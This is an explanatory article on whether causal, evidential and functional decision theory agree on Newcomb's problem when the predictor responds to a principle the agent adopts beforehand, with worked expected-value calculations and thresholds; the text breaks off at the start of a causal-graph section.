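# Do causal, evidential and functional decision theory agree when a predictor responds to an agent's principles?

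## How do the three theories evaluate a choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what each option will lead to. In most versions, she lists the states the world might be in, assigns a number (a utility) to how good each option would be in each state, and weights these utilities by how probable she thinks the states are. The weighted sum is the option's expected value, and she picks the option with the highest one. Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all follow this procedure. They differ only in what probability the agent should give each state when considering a particular option. This difference does not matter in most everyday choices, but it does in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

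### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast her choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as she can get.

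| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If each extra dollar is worth the same to her, dollars can stand in for utilities, and what she should do depends on how probable the two columns are. But "how probable" can mean more than one thing here.

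A student decides not to study for an exam because she would have less fun studying, whether she passes or fails. She has overlooked that studying raises her chance of passing. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns a value of 1 to passing after studying, −8 to failing after studying, 5 to passing without studying, and −2 to failing without studying. Her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

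So the calculation has to account for how the state depends on the option. But "the chance of passing if she studies" can mean either how confident she should be of passing once she learns that she studies, or the chance of passing that her studying would bring about. For the student both are 0.9, so it doesn't matter which she uses. In Newcomb's problem the two readings give different probabilities, because the agent's choice is excellent evidence about the contents of the opaque box but has no influence on them.

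### The three formulas

EDT takes the first reading. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write out all three theories in a common notation. Slightly simplified, the evidential value of an option is

EDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here a is the option, s runs over the possible states, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that a leads to in state s. P is the agent's credence function, meaning her degrees of confidence in the various ways things might be. P(s | a) is her confidence in s conditional on her doing a, and it equals P(s and a) divided by P(a). The sum adds up one term for each state. In words, the agent asks how good things are likely to be given that she does a. (The division makes no sense when P(a) is zero, so an agent already certain that she will two-box cannot work out a value for one-boxing at all.)

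CDT takes the second reading, and there are several ways of writing it down. David Lewis's version of 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives alongside its rivals, is

CDT(a) = Σₖ P(K) · u(a, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present options. For the student, one is roughly "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't", and another is "I would pass either way". u(a, K) is the utility of doing a if K is true, and it is weighted by the unconditional probability P(K). Each K already includes any influence the act has on the world, so the agent doesn't need to change her confidence in K when she considers a different option.

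Many authors write CDT using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do operation, which makes CDT easier to compare with FDT. To evaluate do(a), the agent sets the variable for her act to a in her model of the world and recalculates only what the act causally affects. CDT then weights each state by P(s | do(a)), whereas EDT uses P(s | a). In Newcomb's problem, this version of CDT gives the same verdict as Lewis's.

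FDT is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the do operation and apply it somewhere else:

FDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

G is a graph of what the agent believes depends on what. It has arrows for ordinary causes, and also arrows from the result of a computation to whatever reflects that result. FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision function, which takes in her credences and her graph and returns an act. To evaluate an option a, she supposes that this function returns a and recalculates everything in the graph that depends on that output. This includes her own act and, if the predictor made the forecast by working out what the function would return, the forecast too. Levinstein and Soares summarize the change from CDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Functional decision theorists call dependence on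 a computation's result subjunctive dependence, and its exact limits are disputed.

The three formulas agree in a large class of cases. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the formulas return the same values whenever the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision function that produced the act, as in the student's exam. The standard example where this condition fails involves a predictor who has already acted when the agent chooses.

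### Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Under EDT, an agent who one-boxes can be 99 per cent confident that the opaque box is full, and an agent who two-boxes can be 99 per cent confident that it is empty:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

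EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their evidential calculation. This must be a slip, since they reach $990,000 from the same probabilities when they come to FDT.)

For CDT, only two dependency hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever she does. If her credence in the first is p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

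For the causal theorist, the predictor's 99 per cent accuracy still determines how p relates to the agent's expectations about her own choice. She should think the opaque box is almost certainly empty if she is sure she will two-box, and almost certainly full if she is sure she will one-box. Both options have a much higher expected value in the second case, but the difference between them is the same in each.

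| Her credence that she will one-box | Her credence that the opaque box is full (p) | CDT value of one-boxing | CDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

An agent who knows she follows CDT belongs in the top row. She expects to two-box and to find the opaque box empty.

An FDT agent first supposes that her decision function returns "one-box". Because the predictor has modelled that function, the probability that it has filled the box is 0.99, and the option has an expected value of $990,000. She then supposes that the function returns "two-box". The probability of a full box is now 0.01, and the expected value is $11,000, so she one-boxes.

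These figures are exactly the same as EDT's, but FDT and EDT disagree in a case about smoking. In this case, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Schwarz assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to abstaining without cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to abstaining with cancer. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that one smokes and 0.2 given that one doesn't. EDT, applied directly to these numbers, gives −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so it recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 1 whether or not the agent has the gene. FDT also recommends smoking. The gene does not compute the output of anyone's decision function, so the FDT agent holds the probability of cancer fixed as she compares her options.

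Thus, at least on this simple treatment, a CDT agent two-boxes and smokes, an FDT agent one-boxes and smokes, and an EDT agent one-boxes and abstains. Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent who can feel her own desire to smoke already has the evidence about her gene, so smoking adds nothing to it. This reply will also matter for Newcomb's problem, where an agent may know something about herself that the predictor has used.

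### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

Ninety-nine per cent is far more than EDT needs. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, again the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The evidential value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 × q. The value of two-boxing is $1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. One-boxing comes out ahead when

1,000,000q > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

2,000,000q > 1,001,000

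q > 0.5005

If the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, each option has an expected value of $500,500 under EDT. Above that threshold EDT recommends one-boxing, so the predictor only needs to be very slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the $1,000 in the transparent box is small compared with the million. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 0.75.

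A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a predictor may be better at identifying one kind of agent than the other. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability of a full box given two-boxing by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. A predictor who forecast one-boxing for everybody would be right about every one-boxer but would give nobody an evidential reason to one-box, because the box would be full for two-boxers as well.

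FDT has the same threshold as long as the predictor's accuracy comes entirely from the forecast's dependence on the agent's decision function. CDT has no threshold and recommends two-boxing whether the predictor is 50, 99 or 100 per cent accurate. Some philosophers find this hard to accept at 100 per cent, because they think the agent is then in effect choosing between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Howard Sobel, answers that even then an agent who one-boxes and finds her million would have done better by taking both boxes. She has no more control over the contents of the opaque box when the predictor is infallible than when it is fallible.

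### The two arguments

Behind the calculations are two short arguments, and Nozick's interest in the puzzle was that each relies on a principle that decision theorists had taken for granted. The dominance argument is for two-boxing:

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and nothing the agent does now has any causal influence on which.
2. If it is full, two-boxing gets her $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets her $1,000,000.
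3. If it is empty, two-boxing gets her $1,000 and one-boxing gets her nothing.
4. If one option is better than another in every possible state, and the agent's choice has no causal influence on which state obtains, then she ought to prefer the better option.
5. So she ought to take both boxes.

The expected-value argument is for one-boxing:

1. Given that the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is 99 per cent likely to be full. Given that she two-boxes, it is 1 per cent likely to be full.
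2. So the expected value of one-boxing, conditional on her doing it, is $990,000, and that of two-boxing is $11,000.
3. An agent ought to choose the option with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it.
4. So she ought to take only the opaque box.

The two sides agree about the boxes, the payoffs and the predictor's record. They disagree about premise 4 of the dominance argument and premise 3 of the expected-value argument. Premise 4 needs an independence condition, or it would license the student's bad reasoning about her exam. A causal theorist requires the states to be causally independent of the options. An evidential theorist would require them to be probabilistically independent, and in Newcomb's problem they plainly aren't, so dominance reasoning wouldn't apply. A functional theorist can require that the states not depend on the output of the decision function. All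 three can therefore accept some dominance principle, so the bare idea that one should take what is better in every state doesn't settle the dispute between them.

Schwarz gives a stronger argument against one-boxing. Suppose a friend of the agent helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what her well-informed friend would advise, and can follow the advice without waiting for the signal. An evidentialist has to hold that it is rational to ignore advice the agent already knows. That is uncomfortable, but it does not refute evidentialism, since the evidentialist can answer that a choice has to fit the information the agent actually has. One-boxers can also object that agents who reason like two-boxers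 predictably end up with less money.

### A predictor who is just another person

It is tempting to dismiss all this on the ground that no such predictor exists. But the structure doesn't need one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with familiar sums: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. Now let the two be psychological twins, who reason alike and know it. For either of them the payoff table is the one for Newcomb's problem, with "my twin cooperates" in the place of "the opaque box is full", as Lewis observed in 1979. CDT recommends defecting, and EDT and FDT recommend cooperating. Nor does the likeness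 have to be perfect. Schwarz considers prisoners who face five years each if both confess and one year each if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. If one prisoner is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does, her expected sentence is 4 years given that she confesses and 2.4 years given that she stays silent. EDT recommends silence on the strength of a resemblance that many siblings or old colleagues might have. CDT still recommends confessing. (The case for FDT is less clear at 80 per cent, because it depends on why the two tend to choose alike.)

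### How philosophers divide

Nozick wrote that almost all the friends and students he tried Newcomb's problem on found the answer obvious, yet they seemed to "divide almost evenly" over what it was (quoted in Spencer's review *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Professional philosophers are also divided. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited to the most recent PhilPapers Survey, in 2020, completed it, or 23 per cent. Of the 1,071 who gave a substantive answer on Newcomb's problem, 418 accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 334 towards one box. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists these shares as 39.0 and 31.2 per cent, with roughly 30 per cent choosing some other response. The remaining 714 respondents skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough.

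These figures are only a rough guide to philosophers' views. Fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and two in five respondents took no position on this question. Bourget and Chalmers also warn against comparing the main results with those of their 2009 survey, which drew on a narrower population and counted answers differently, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether opinion has changed. And the question was "one box or two boxes?", so a one-boxer might have EDT, FDT or no theory at all in mind. Still, two-boxing has a modest lead among those who took a side, though neither answer has a majority of all respondents.

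The survey question was about an act, and in the usual story the predictor also forecasts an act, by an unspecified method. Suppose the method is to find out which principle of choice the agent has adopted. A principle here is a general rule for what to do in each situation of a certain kind, and an agent who adopts one accepts it as her guide but can still act against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial agreement along these lines. A causal decision theorist can grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, because the disposition brings about the favourable forecast, and still maintain that the later act of one-boxing is irrational. Adopting a principle is also a choice, and it can come before the prediction. If the predictor responds to the agent's principle, do the three theories still disagree?

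## What can a predictor respond to?

What a predictor can respond to depends on what it examines and whether the agent can still change it. The usual telling of Newcomb's problem specifies neither. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) adds a facility with two rooms. In the examination room, the predictor may measure a visitor's height, weight, head size or brain, and it may also know her age, her grades and where she was born. It then makes its forecast and fills the boxes. After that, she enters the deliberation room, where she has pencil, paper and plenty of time. She may have already made up her mind, but she can reconsider and reach a different conclusion. The order of the rooms matters because any thinking she did before the forecast could have causally influenced it.

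### From genes to the act

Anything that tends to go with visitors' later choices can serve as a basis for the forecast. The main candidates fall into a rough causal order. Genes and upbringing help to form a person's character, and her character makes some principles more attractive to her than others. A principle leads her to a plan for a particular occasion, the plan leads to an intention, and the intention leads to the act. (Real people are less tidy. They act on impulse, and what they do repeatedly also shapes their character.)

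| Basis | What the predictor might find | Can the agent change it by adopting a principle beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Genes or upbringing | A gene that is common among two-boxers | No |
| Character | She is cautious, or hates to leave money behind | Slowly, if at all |
| Adopted principle | She has accepted "take one box" as her guide | Yes, directly |
| Plan | She has worked out what she will do at the facility tomorrow | Yes, if she plans by her principle |
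| Intention | She has settled on taking the opaque box alone | Yes, if she forms it by her principle |
| Act | She has taken the opaque box alone | Yes, if she acts on her principle |

The last row is included only to complete the order. If the predictor waited to see what the agent did before filling the box, her act would cause the contents, and CDT would recommend one-boxing, as the other theories do. A forecast based on the agent's intention can also come too late to leave much of a puzzle. Neal mentions a proposal by Peter Slezak to use brain recordings, which can reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls this ridiculous because the agent would have less than half a second between the forecast and her choice, and Newcomb's problem requires that she have time to think.

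At the other end of the order, a predictor might use only a gene or a place of birth. Neal argues that statistical patterns of this general sort, together with present-day technology, could make a predictor accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, which requires accuracy only slightly above 50 per cent. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the visitor's thoughts.

Whether genetic cases belong with the others is disputed. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) distinguishes a predictor who genuinely forecasts a decision from one who interferes to make the agent choose as predicted. It treats a gene that influences choices as equivalent to the interfering predictor, and argues that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, agree in such cases. If that is right, the smoking case is a poor guide to Newcomb's problem. Even if the equivalence fails, the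 cases differ in practice, because a principle the agent adopts as an adult can affect a forecast based on that principle but not one based on her DNA.

### Where the agent intervenes

Two problems can have the same payoff table as Newcomb's and still differ in the causal structure that makes the predictor's forecasts match the agent's acts. Decision theories differ over which variable in that structure the agent should think of herself as intervening on. Intervening means applying Pearl's do operation, which works on any variable in the structure.

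CDT is usually stated in terms of interventions on the act, which leave the forecast unchanged. But the agent can also intervene earlier, on her principle. Suppose the predictor reads principles, and the agent sets hers to "take one box" before the predictor examines her. This changes the forecast and very probably her later act. Both calculations are causal, but they give different results because one starts from the act and the other from the principle.

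FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function, which is harder to place in the order because it is not an event at a particular time. A deterministic function has only one possible output for a given input, so when an FDT agent compares two outputs, at least one of them is logically impossible. EDT only conditions on the act, so it doesn't intervene anywhere.

Sorting the theories this way doesn't show which point is the right one, and perhaps more than one matters. A theory could have separate standards for choosing a principle and for choosing an act, and then someone might adopt the best principle but act irrationally by following it.

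Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds a variable D for the decision theory an agent follows, separate from the variable A for her act. Newcomb's problem then depends crucially on whether D influences the forecast or the forecast rests on traits like age, sex or education. Sjölander measures a theory's performance by imagining that someone makes a whole population follow it, for example through teaching or policy. Teaching everyone to one-box would lead the predictor to fill the opaque boxes if the forecast depends on D, but would not change their contents if the predictor looks only at age and sex.

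*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly distinguishes a decision from the decision rule that produces it. The two are easy to confuse when the agent has nothing to observe, since her rule is then a single instruction. But if she can see into the boxes, her rule might be "take one box if it is full and both if it is empty". She will carry out only one half of this rule, but a predictor of the rule has to consider both halves.

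### What a principle is

Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, writes in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) that principles of action group acts under a general heading, so that a person treats the acts in the group alike. Someone who adopts "never lend money to relatives" stops weighing each cousin's request on its merits. Each refusal then stands for the whole class, because one exception would give her and her cousins a reason to expect others.

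The grouping also makes a principle useful to a predictor. Nozick compares principles with scientific laws. The law of falling bodies covers objects that nobody has dropped yet. But if every coin in his pocket happens to be a dime, we can't infer that another coin would be a dime if it were in there. Similarly, a person's past actions support a prediction about a new situation only if something general connects them. Few people have ever faced Newcomb's boxes, so a predictor usually has no record of a person's choices there, but it can still predict the choice if it knows the person's principle.

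Other people treat a person's principles as evidence of what she will do, whereas she uses them to decide. Nozick describes principles, from the holder's side, as "devices that help determine what he will (decide to) do". In Newcomb's problem, adopting a principle can therefore influence both the agent's act and, through the predictor's examination of her, the forecast.

Principles can influence acts to different degrees. Nozick thinks we can count on a principled person to resist ordinary temptations, though perhaps not extremely large ones. In his main example, which draws on the psychologist George Ainslie, taking a small reward soon rules out getting a larger one later. The person prefers the larger reward when both are far off. As the small one gets close, it looks better for a while, and a principle can help her resist it during that time. The visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem might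 be similarly tempting, but the comparison is imperfect because giving in to temptation causes the person to lose the larger reward, while taking both boxes doesn't remove anything from the opaque box.

It is less obvious that an agent can adopt a principle at will. Nozick asks whether a person could come to hold a principle merely because it is useful for others to see that he holds it, or whether he would have to think it correct. If adopting a principle required believing it correct, an agent could not adopt "take one box" merely because it pays. But accepting a rule as a guide seems to require less. People adopt rules about diet or spending because the rules work, without thinking that the exact limits they set are correct.

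Several neighbouring things are easy to confuse with a principle:

- A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, whether or not the person knows of it or approves of it. Somebody may be disposed to grab visible cash while sincerely holding a principle against it.
- A plan covers a particular occasion, such as tomorrow's visit to the facility, and lapses when the occasion has passed.
- An intention is narrower still. It settles on one act, and a person can have one without any general rule behind it.
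- Binding removes the later choice altogether.

Nozick calls principles "a form of binding", but he means something like a contract, which a person can break. Schwarz uses "binding" in a stricter sense, taken from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in which an agent who binds herself to one-box turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that she should do this if she gets the chance before the prediction. An agent who has only adopted a principle still has to decide when she reaches the boxes.

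Some principles are also easier to detect than others. Nozick notes that fitting a principle closely to circumstances can make it harder for other people to check that someone is following it. In an example he takes from the economist Robert Wilson, auditors keep to fixed rules that outsiders can verify, even when other methods would reveal more about a firm. A predictor might likewise find it much easier to tell that an agent follows "take one box" than that it follows "take one box unless the prediction has already been made and nobody will ever know".

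### Two kinds of principle-reader

Suppose Ann has adopted the principle "take one box". Ben has adopted "do whatever has the highest expected value conditional on my doing it", and has worked out that this also means taking one box. An output-reader is a predictor that responds only to which act a principle yields, so it fills the opaque box for both. A content-reader rewards the principle itself, or the reasoning behind it, whatever act results. It might reward short rules and penalize calculation, in which case it leaves Ben's box empty even though he does the same thing as Ann. One can tell which kind of predictor one is facing by holding the act fixed, varying how the agent arrives at it, and seeing whether the payoff changes.

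Decision problems divide along the same line. In some, the payoffs depend only on the decisions the agent makes or would make. Newcomb's problem in its usual form is one of these, since the predictor responds only to whether the agent will take one box, not to why. In others, the payoffs depend on the agent's algorithm, meaning the procedure she uses to reach her decision. For example, a predictor might pay $1,000,000 to people who choose an option because its name comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to people who choose the same option because they compared the payoffs.

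A sensible way of choosing can do badly against a content-reader, which responds to an agent's theory itself rather than to the choices it produces. It's easy to construct a content-reader that any given theory will lose to, such as one that pays everybody except causal decision theorists. The resulting losses would show whom the predictor favours, but very little about how to choose. This limits what we can learn from the old taunt against two-boxers, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) takes as a starting point. The taunt has some force when the predictor is an output-reader, because the two-boxer could have had the favourable forecast by being someone who would act differently. (A causal theorist will answer that the predictor is then rewarding an irrational act in advance.) It has almost no force when the predictor penalises the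 two-boxer's theory as such. How FDT fares with content-readers depends on what its decision function is supposed to include.

Ordinary people who look like content-readers may be output-readers who use content as a clue. Nozick says that if he had to rely on someone's principle, he would want that person to believe it was correct, and that he might refuse to take risks with anyone who didn't. His reason is that a person who holds a principle only to reassure others may drop it when there is money to be made. He is an output-reader, because he cares about sincerity as evidence of what the person will do. He would be a content-reader if he turned the insincere person away even when he was certain that the person would keep their word.

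### The standard case

The simplest case to reason about has an output-reader, two principles and a fixed order of events:

1. The agent adopts either "take one box" or "take both".
2. The predictor examines her and identifies her principle correctly with probability r, the reading accuracy.
3. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it reads "take one box", and nothing if it reads "take both". The transparent box holds $1,000 either way.
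4. The agent comes to the boxes, without seeing into the opaque one, and acts as her principle says with probability f, the fidelity.

The two principles have the same r and the same f, and whether the predictor misreads her is independent of whether she strays. She knows all this. As in Neal's version, she cares only about the money and plays once, so she has no reputation to protect. She loses nothing by adopting a principle or by breaking it. This last assumption departs from Nozick, who thinks principles are useful partly because they make deviating worse for the agent. Without the assumption, she would have an extra reason to keep to her principle that had nothing to do with the predictor.

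The predictor's accuracy about principles is not the same as its accuracy about acts. Its forecast matches the act if it reads her correctly and she keeps to her principle, or if it misreads her and she strays. The probability of a match is therefore

rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)

With r = 0.99 and f = 0.9, this comes to 0.891 + 0.001 = 0.892. If f were 0.5, the result would be 0.5 however well the predictor read her, because nobody could learn anything about what she was going to do from her principle.

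A predictor can also be equally accurate about both principles without being equally accurate about both acts. Suppose that r is still 0.99 and f is still 0.9, and that of 10,000 agents, 1,000 have adopted "take one box" and 9,000 "take both". Of the 1,000, 900 take one box, and 891 of these get the million. Of the 9,000, 900 break their principle and take one box, and 9 of these get the million. So 1,800 agents take one box, and the forecast is right for 900 of them, or half. The other 8,200 take both boxes, and the forecast is right for 8,020 of them, or about 98 per cent. The forecast is right far less often for one-boxers because half of them have broken their principle.

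What the agent knows about herself also matters. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem requires that nothing she knows while deliberating changes how likely she thinks the forecast is to be correct, given either act. An agent who remembers which principle she adopted doesn't meet this condition. If r is 0.99 and she has adopted "take one box", she should be 99 per cent confident that the forecast is correct if she takes one box, but only 1 per cent confident if she takes both. By Neal's definition, she no longer faces Newcomb's problem when she reaches the boxes, even though all she did to the predictor was let it read her principle.

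## Do the theories agree when the principle is adopted before the prediction?

The theories agree in the standard case, because adopting a principle before the predictor examines the agent is both evidence about the prediction and a cause of it. In the earlier calculations, the agent chose which boxes to take, and that choice came too late to affect the prediction. Now suppose she chooses before the examination whether to adopt the principle "take one box" or the principle "take both".

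### What each principle is worth to someone who adopts it

If she adopts "take one box", the predictor reads her correctly with probability r and fills the opaque box. She will take the opaque box whatever she does later, so this part of her winnings is worth r × $1,000,000 whether or not she keeps to her principle. She gets the visible $1,000 only if she strays, which has probability 1 − f. If she adopts "take both", the opaque box is full only if the predictor misreads her, and she gets the visible $1,000 if she keeps to her principle. So the expected values in dollars are

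Adopting "take one box": r × 1,000,000 + (1 − f) × 1,000

Adopting "take both": (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + f × 1,000

With r = 0.99 and f = 0.95, adopting "take one box" is worth 990,000 + 50 = $990,050, and adopting "take both" is worth 10,000 + 950 = $10,950. The same totals come from listing the four things that can happen and weighting each payoff by its probability:

| What happens | Probability | Payoff if she adopted "take one box" | Payoff if she adopted "take both" |
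|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads her correctly, she keeps to her principle | 0.9405 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor reads her correctly, she strays | 0.0495 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Predictor misreads her, she keeps to her principle | 0.0095 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor misreads her, she strays | 0.0005 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Subtracting one formula from the other, "take one box" is the better principle to adopt when

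(2r − 1) × 1,000,000 > (2f − 1) × 1,000

r > 0.5 + (2f − 1)/2,000

If she always keeps to her principle (f = 1), the threshold is r = 0.5005. This equals EDT's threshold for the act of one-boxing, because a predictor who is right about the principle is then also right about the act. With f = 0.95, the threshold drops to 0.50045.

The two principles could also have different fidelities. A causal theorist might expect to take both boxes whichever principle she adopts, so her fidelity is 0 to "take one box" and 1 to "take both". Adopting "take one box" is then worth $991,000 to her, and adopting "take both" is worth $11,000. Together, the two fidelities can change the difference in value by at most $1,000 in either direction, so adopting "take one box" is worth more whenever r is above 0.5005, whatever the fidelities.

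Fidelity to the principle matters so little here because the predictor pays the agent for adopting it, and only $1,000 depends on the act. In other cases, fidelity can determine what the agent should do. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy for her to follow is to go and not drink, but she would probably fail to follow it, so she should stay at home. The formulas above therefore give the value of adopting a principle, including the risk that the agent won't follow it.

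### Why all three theories give these values

CDT uses different dependency hypotheses before the examination than at the boxes. At the boxes, every relevant hypothesis holds the contents fixed whatever the agent does. Before the examination, the contents can depend on which principle she adopts. Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor's method either works on her or gives exactly the wrong result. She is then 99 per cent confident that the box will be full if she adopts "take one box" and empty if she adopts "take both", and 1 per cent confident of the reverse. Weighting the outcomes by these credences gives a 0.99 probability of a full box if she adopts "take one box" and 0.01 if she adopts "take both". Adoption also influences her later act, which she will perform as the principle directs with probability f. CDT therefore assigns an expected value of $990,050 to adopting "take one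 box" and $10,950 to adopting "take both".

An EDT agent asks how confident she should be that the box is full given that she adopts each principle, and the answers are again 0.99 and 0.01. Her adoption is evidence about the reading only because it helps to cause it, so the evidence is exactly as strong as the causal influence. The same is true of her later act.

An FDT agent supposes that her decision function, when she faces the choice of a principle, returns "adopt 'take one box'". Her adoption depends on that output, and the predictor's reading and her later act depend on her adoption through ordinary causes. It makes no difference whether the predictor modelled her decision function or merely found the principle written in her diary. This is an instance of the general condition that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the three formulas to coincide, since her choice causes everything that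 correlates with it apart from the function that produced it. (The same function will later choose her act at the boxes, which may tell her something about f. But no value of f changes the verdict when r is 0.99.)

### The assumptions behind the agreement

The derivation uses four assumptions:

1. Adoption causes the reading. The agent adopts her principle before the examination, and the predictor responds to what she has adopted.
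2. Nothing else links adoption to the prediction. No trait of hers both attracts her to a principle and influences the forecast by another route.
3. The predictor is an output-reader, responding only to the act that the principle yields.
4. Adoption is a real option. She can adopt either principle, at no cost.

If all four hold and r is above 0.5005, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend adopting "take one box". This agreement about which principle to adopt doesn't settle which act is rational at the boxes, where the dominance argument for two-boxing is as strong as before.

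Without the second assumption, the theories can disagree about how much a principle is worth. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it reads the agent's principle with 99 per cent accuracy. On tails it ignores her principle and fills the box if she has a certain gene, which she cannot test for. Half the population has the gene, including 80 per cent of those who adopt "take one box" and 20 per cent of those who adopt "take both". For EDT, the probability of a full box is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.895 if she adopts "take one box" and 0.105 if she adopts "take both". CDT holds the probability of the gene at 0.5, because adopting a principle doesn't change anybody's genes, and gets 0.745 and 0.255. FDT gives the same probabilities as CDT. All three theories still recommend "take one box", but EDT values it more highly than the other two do.

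Now suppose the coin always lands tails. EDT compares 0.8 with 0.2 and still recommends "take one box". CDT and FDT compare 0.5 with 0.5, and since only the visible $1,000 now depends on the principle, they recommend "take both". Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar contrast, citing the philosopher Simon Burgess. They imagine offering a causal decision theorist two ways to bind herself. The first, offered before the predictor makes its forecast, would bind her to take one box. The second would bind her not to smoke, in the case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. She would gladly accept the first and reject the second, because binding herself would change the forecast but not the lesion.

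An agent might also be unsure whether the examination has already happened. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treats the problem as a game between the agent and a superior being, and finds that whether she one-boxes or two-boxes depends on whether her probability for the order of moves passes a threshold. Adoption under CDT has a similar threshold. Let t be her probability that she is adopting her principle before the examination. If she is too late, her principle has no influence on the opaque box. With r = 0.99 and f = 1, adopting "take one box" is better if t × 980,000 > 1,000, so t only has to be slightly more than one in a thousand.

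The agent also has to know what the predictor rewards. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a variant called Newcomb's Revenge, which has the same two boxes. A demon has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everybody should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and people committed to one-boxing in the original problem will find only $1,000. Schwarz concludes that we can't say whether we would do better as one-boxers or as two-boxers without more information about which problem we are likely to face.

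The three theories agree in this example. With r = 0.99 for both predictors and f = 1, an agent who has adopted "take one box" gets on average $979,000 more in Newcomb's problem, and $980,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge, than one who has adopted "take both". If she thinks the two problems equally likely, she should adopt "take both" according to CDT, EDT and FDT, because its expected payoff is $500 higher. So the theories can agree on which principle to adopt even when it isn't "take one box". In a comment under Schwarz's post, a reader objects that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas revengeful demons are rare. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how common each kind of predictor is, not about the theories.

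### The same result in a causal graph

A mechanised causal graph shows why the theories stop disagreeing when the agent chooses a principle instead of an act. Each variable in such a graph has arrows from its direct causes and from its mechanism, which fixes how probable the variable's values are given those causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In the graph of Newcomb's problem in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the decision rule has one arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism of the prediction, which has an arrow to the prediction. The decision and the prediction together determine the agent's utility.

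Call the decision D, the decision rule R and the utility U, and let E stand for expected value. The theories then calculate
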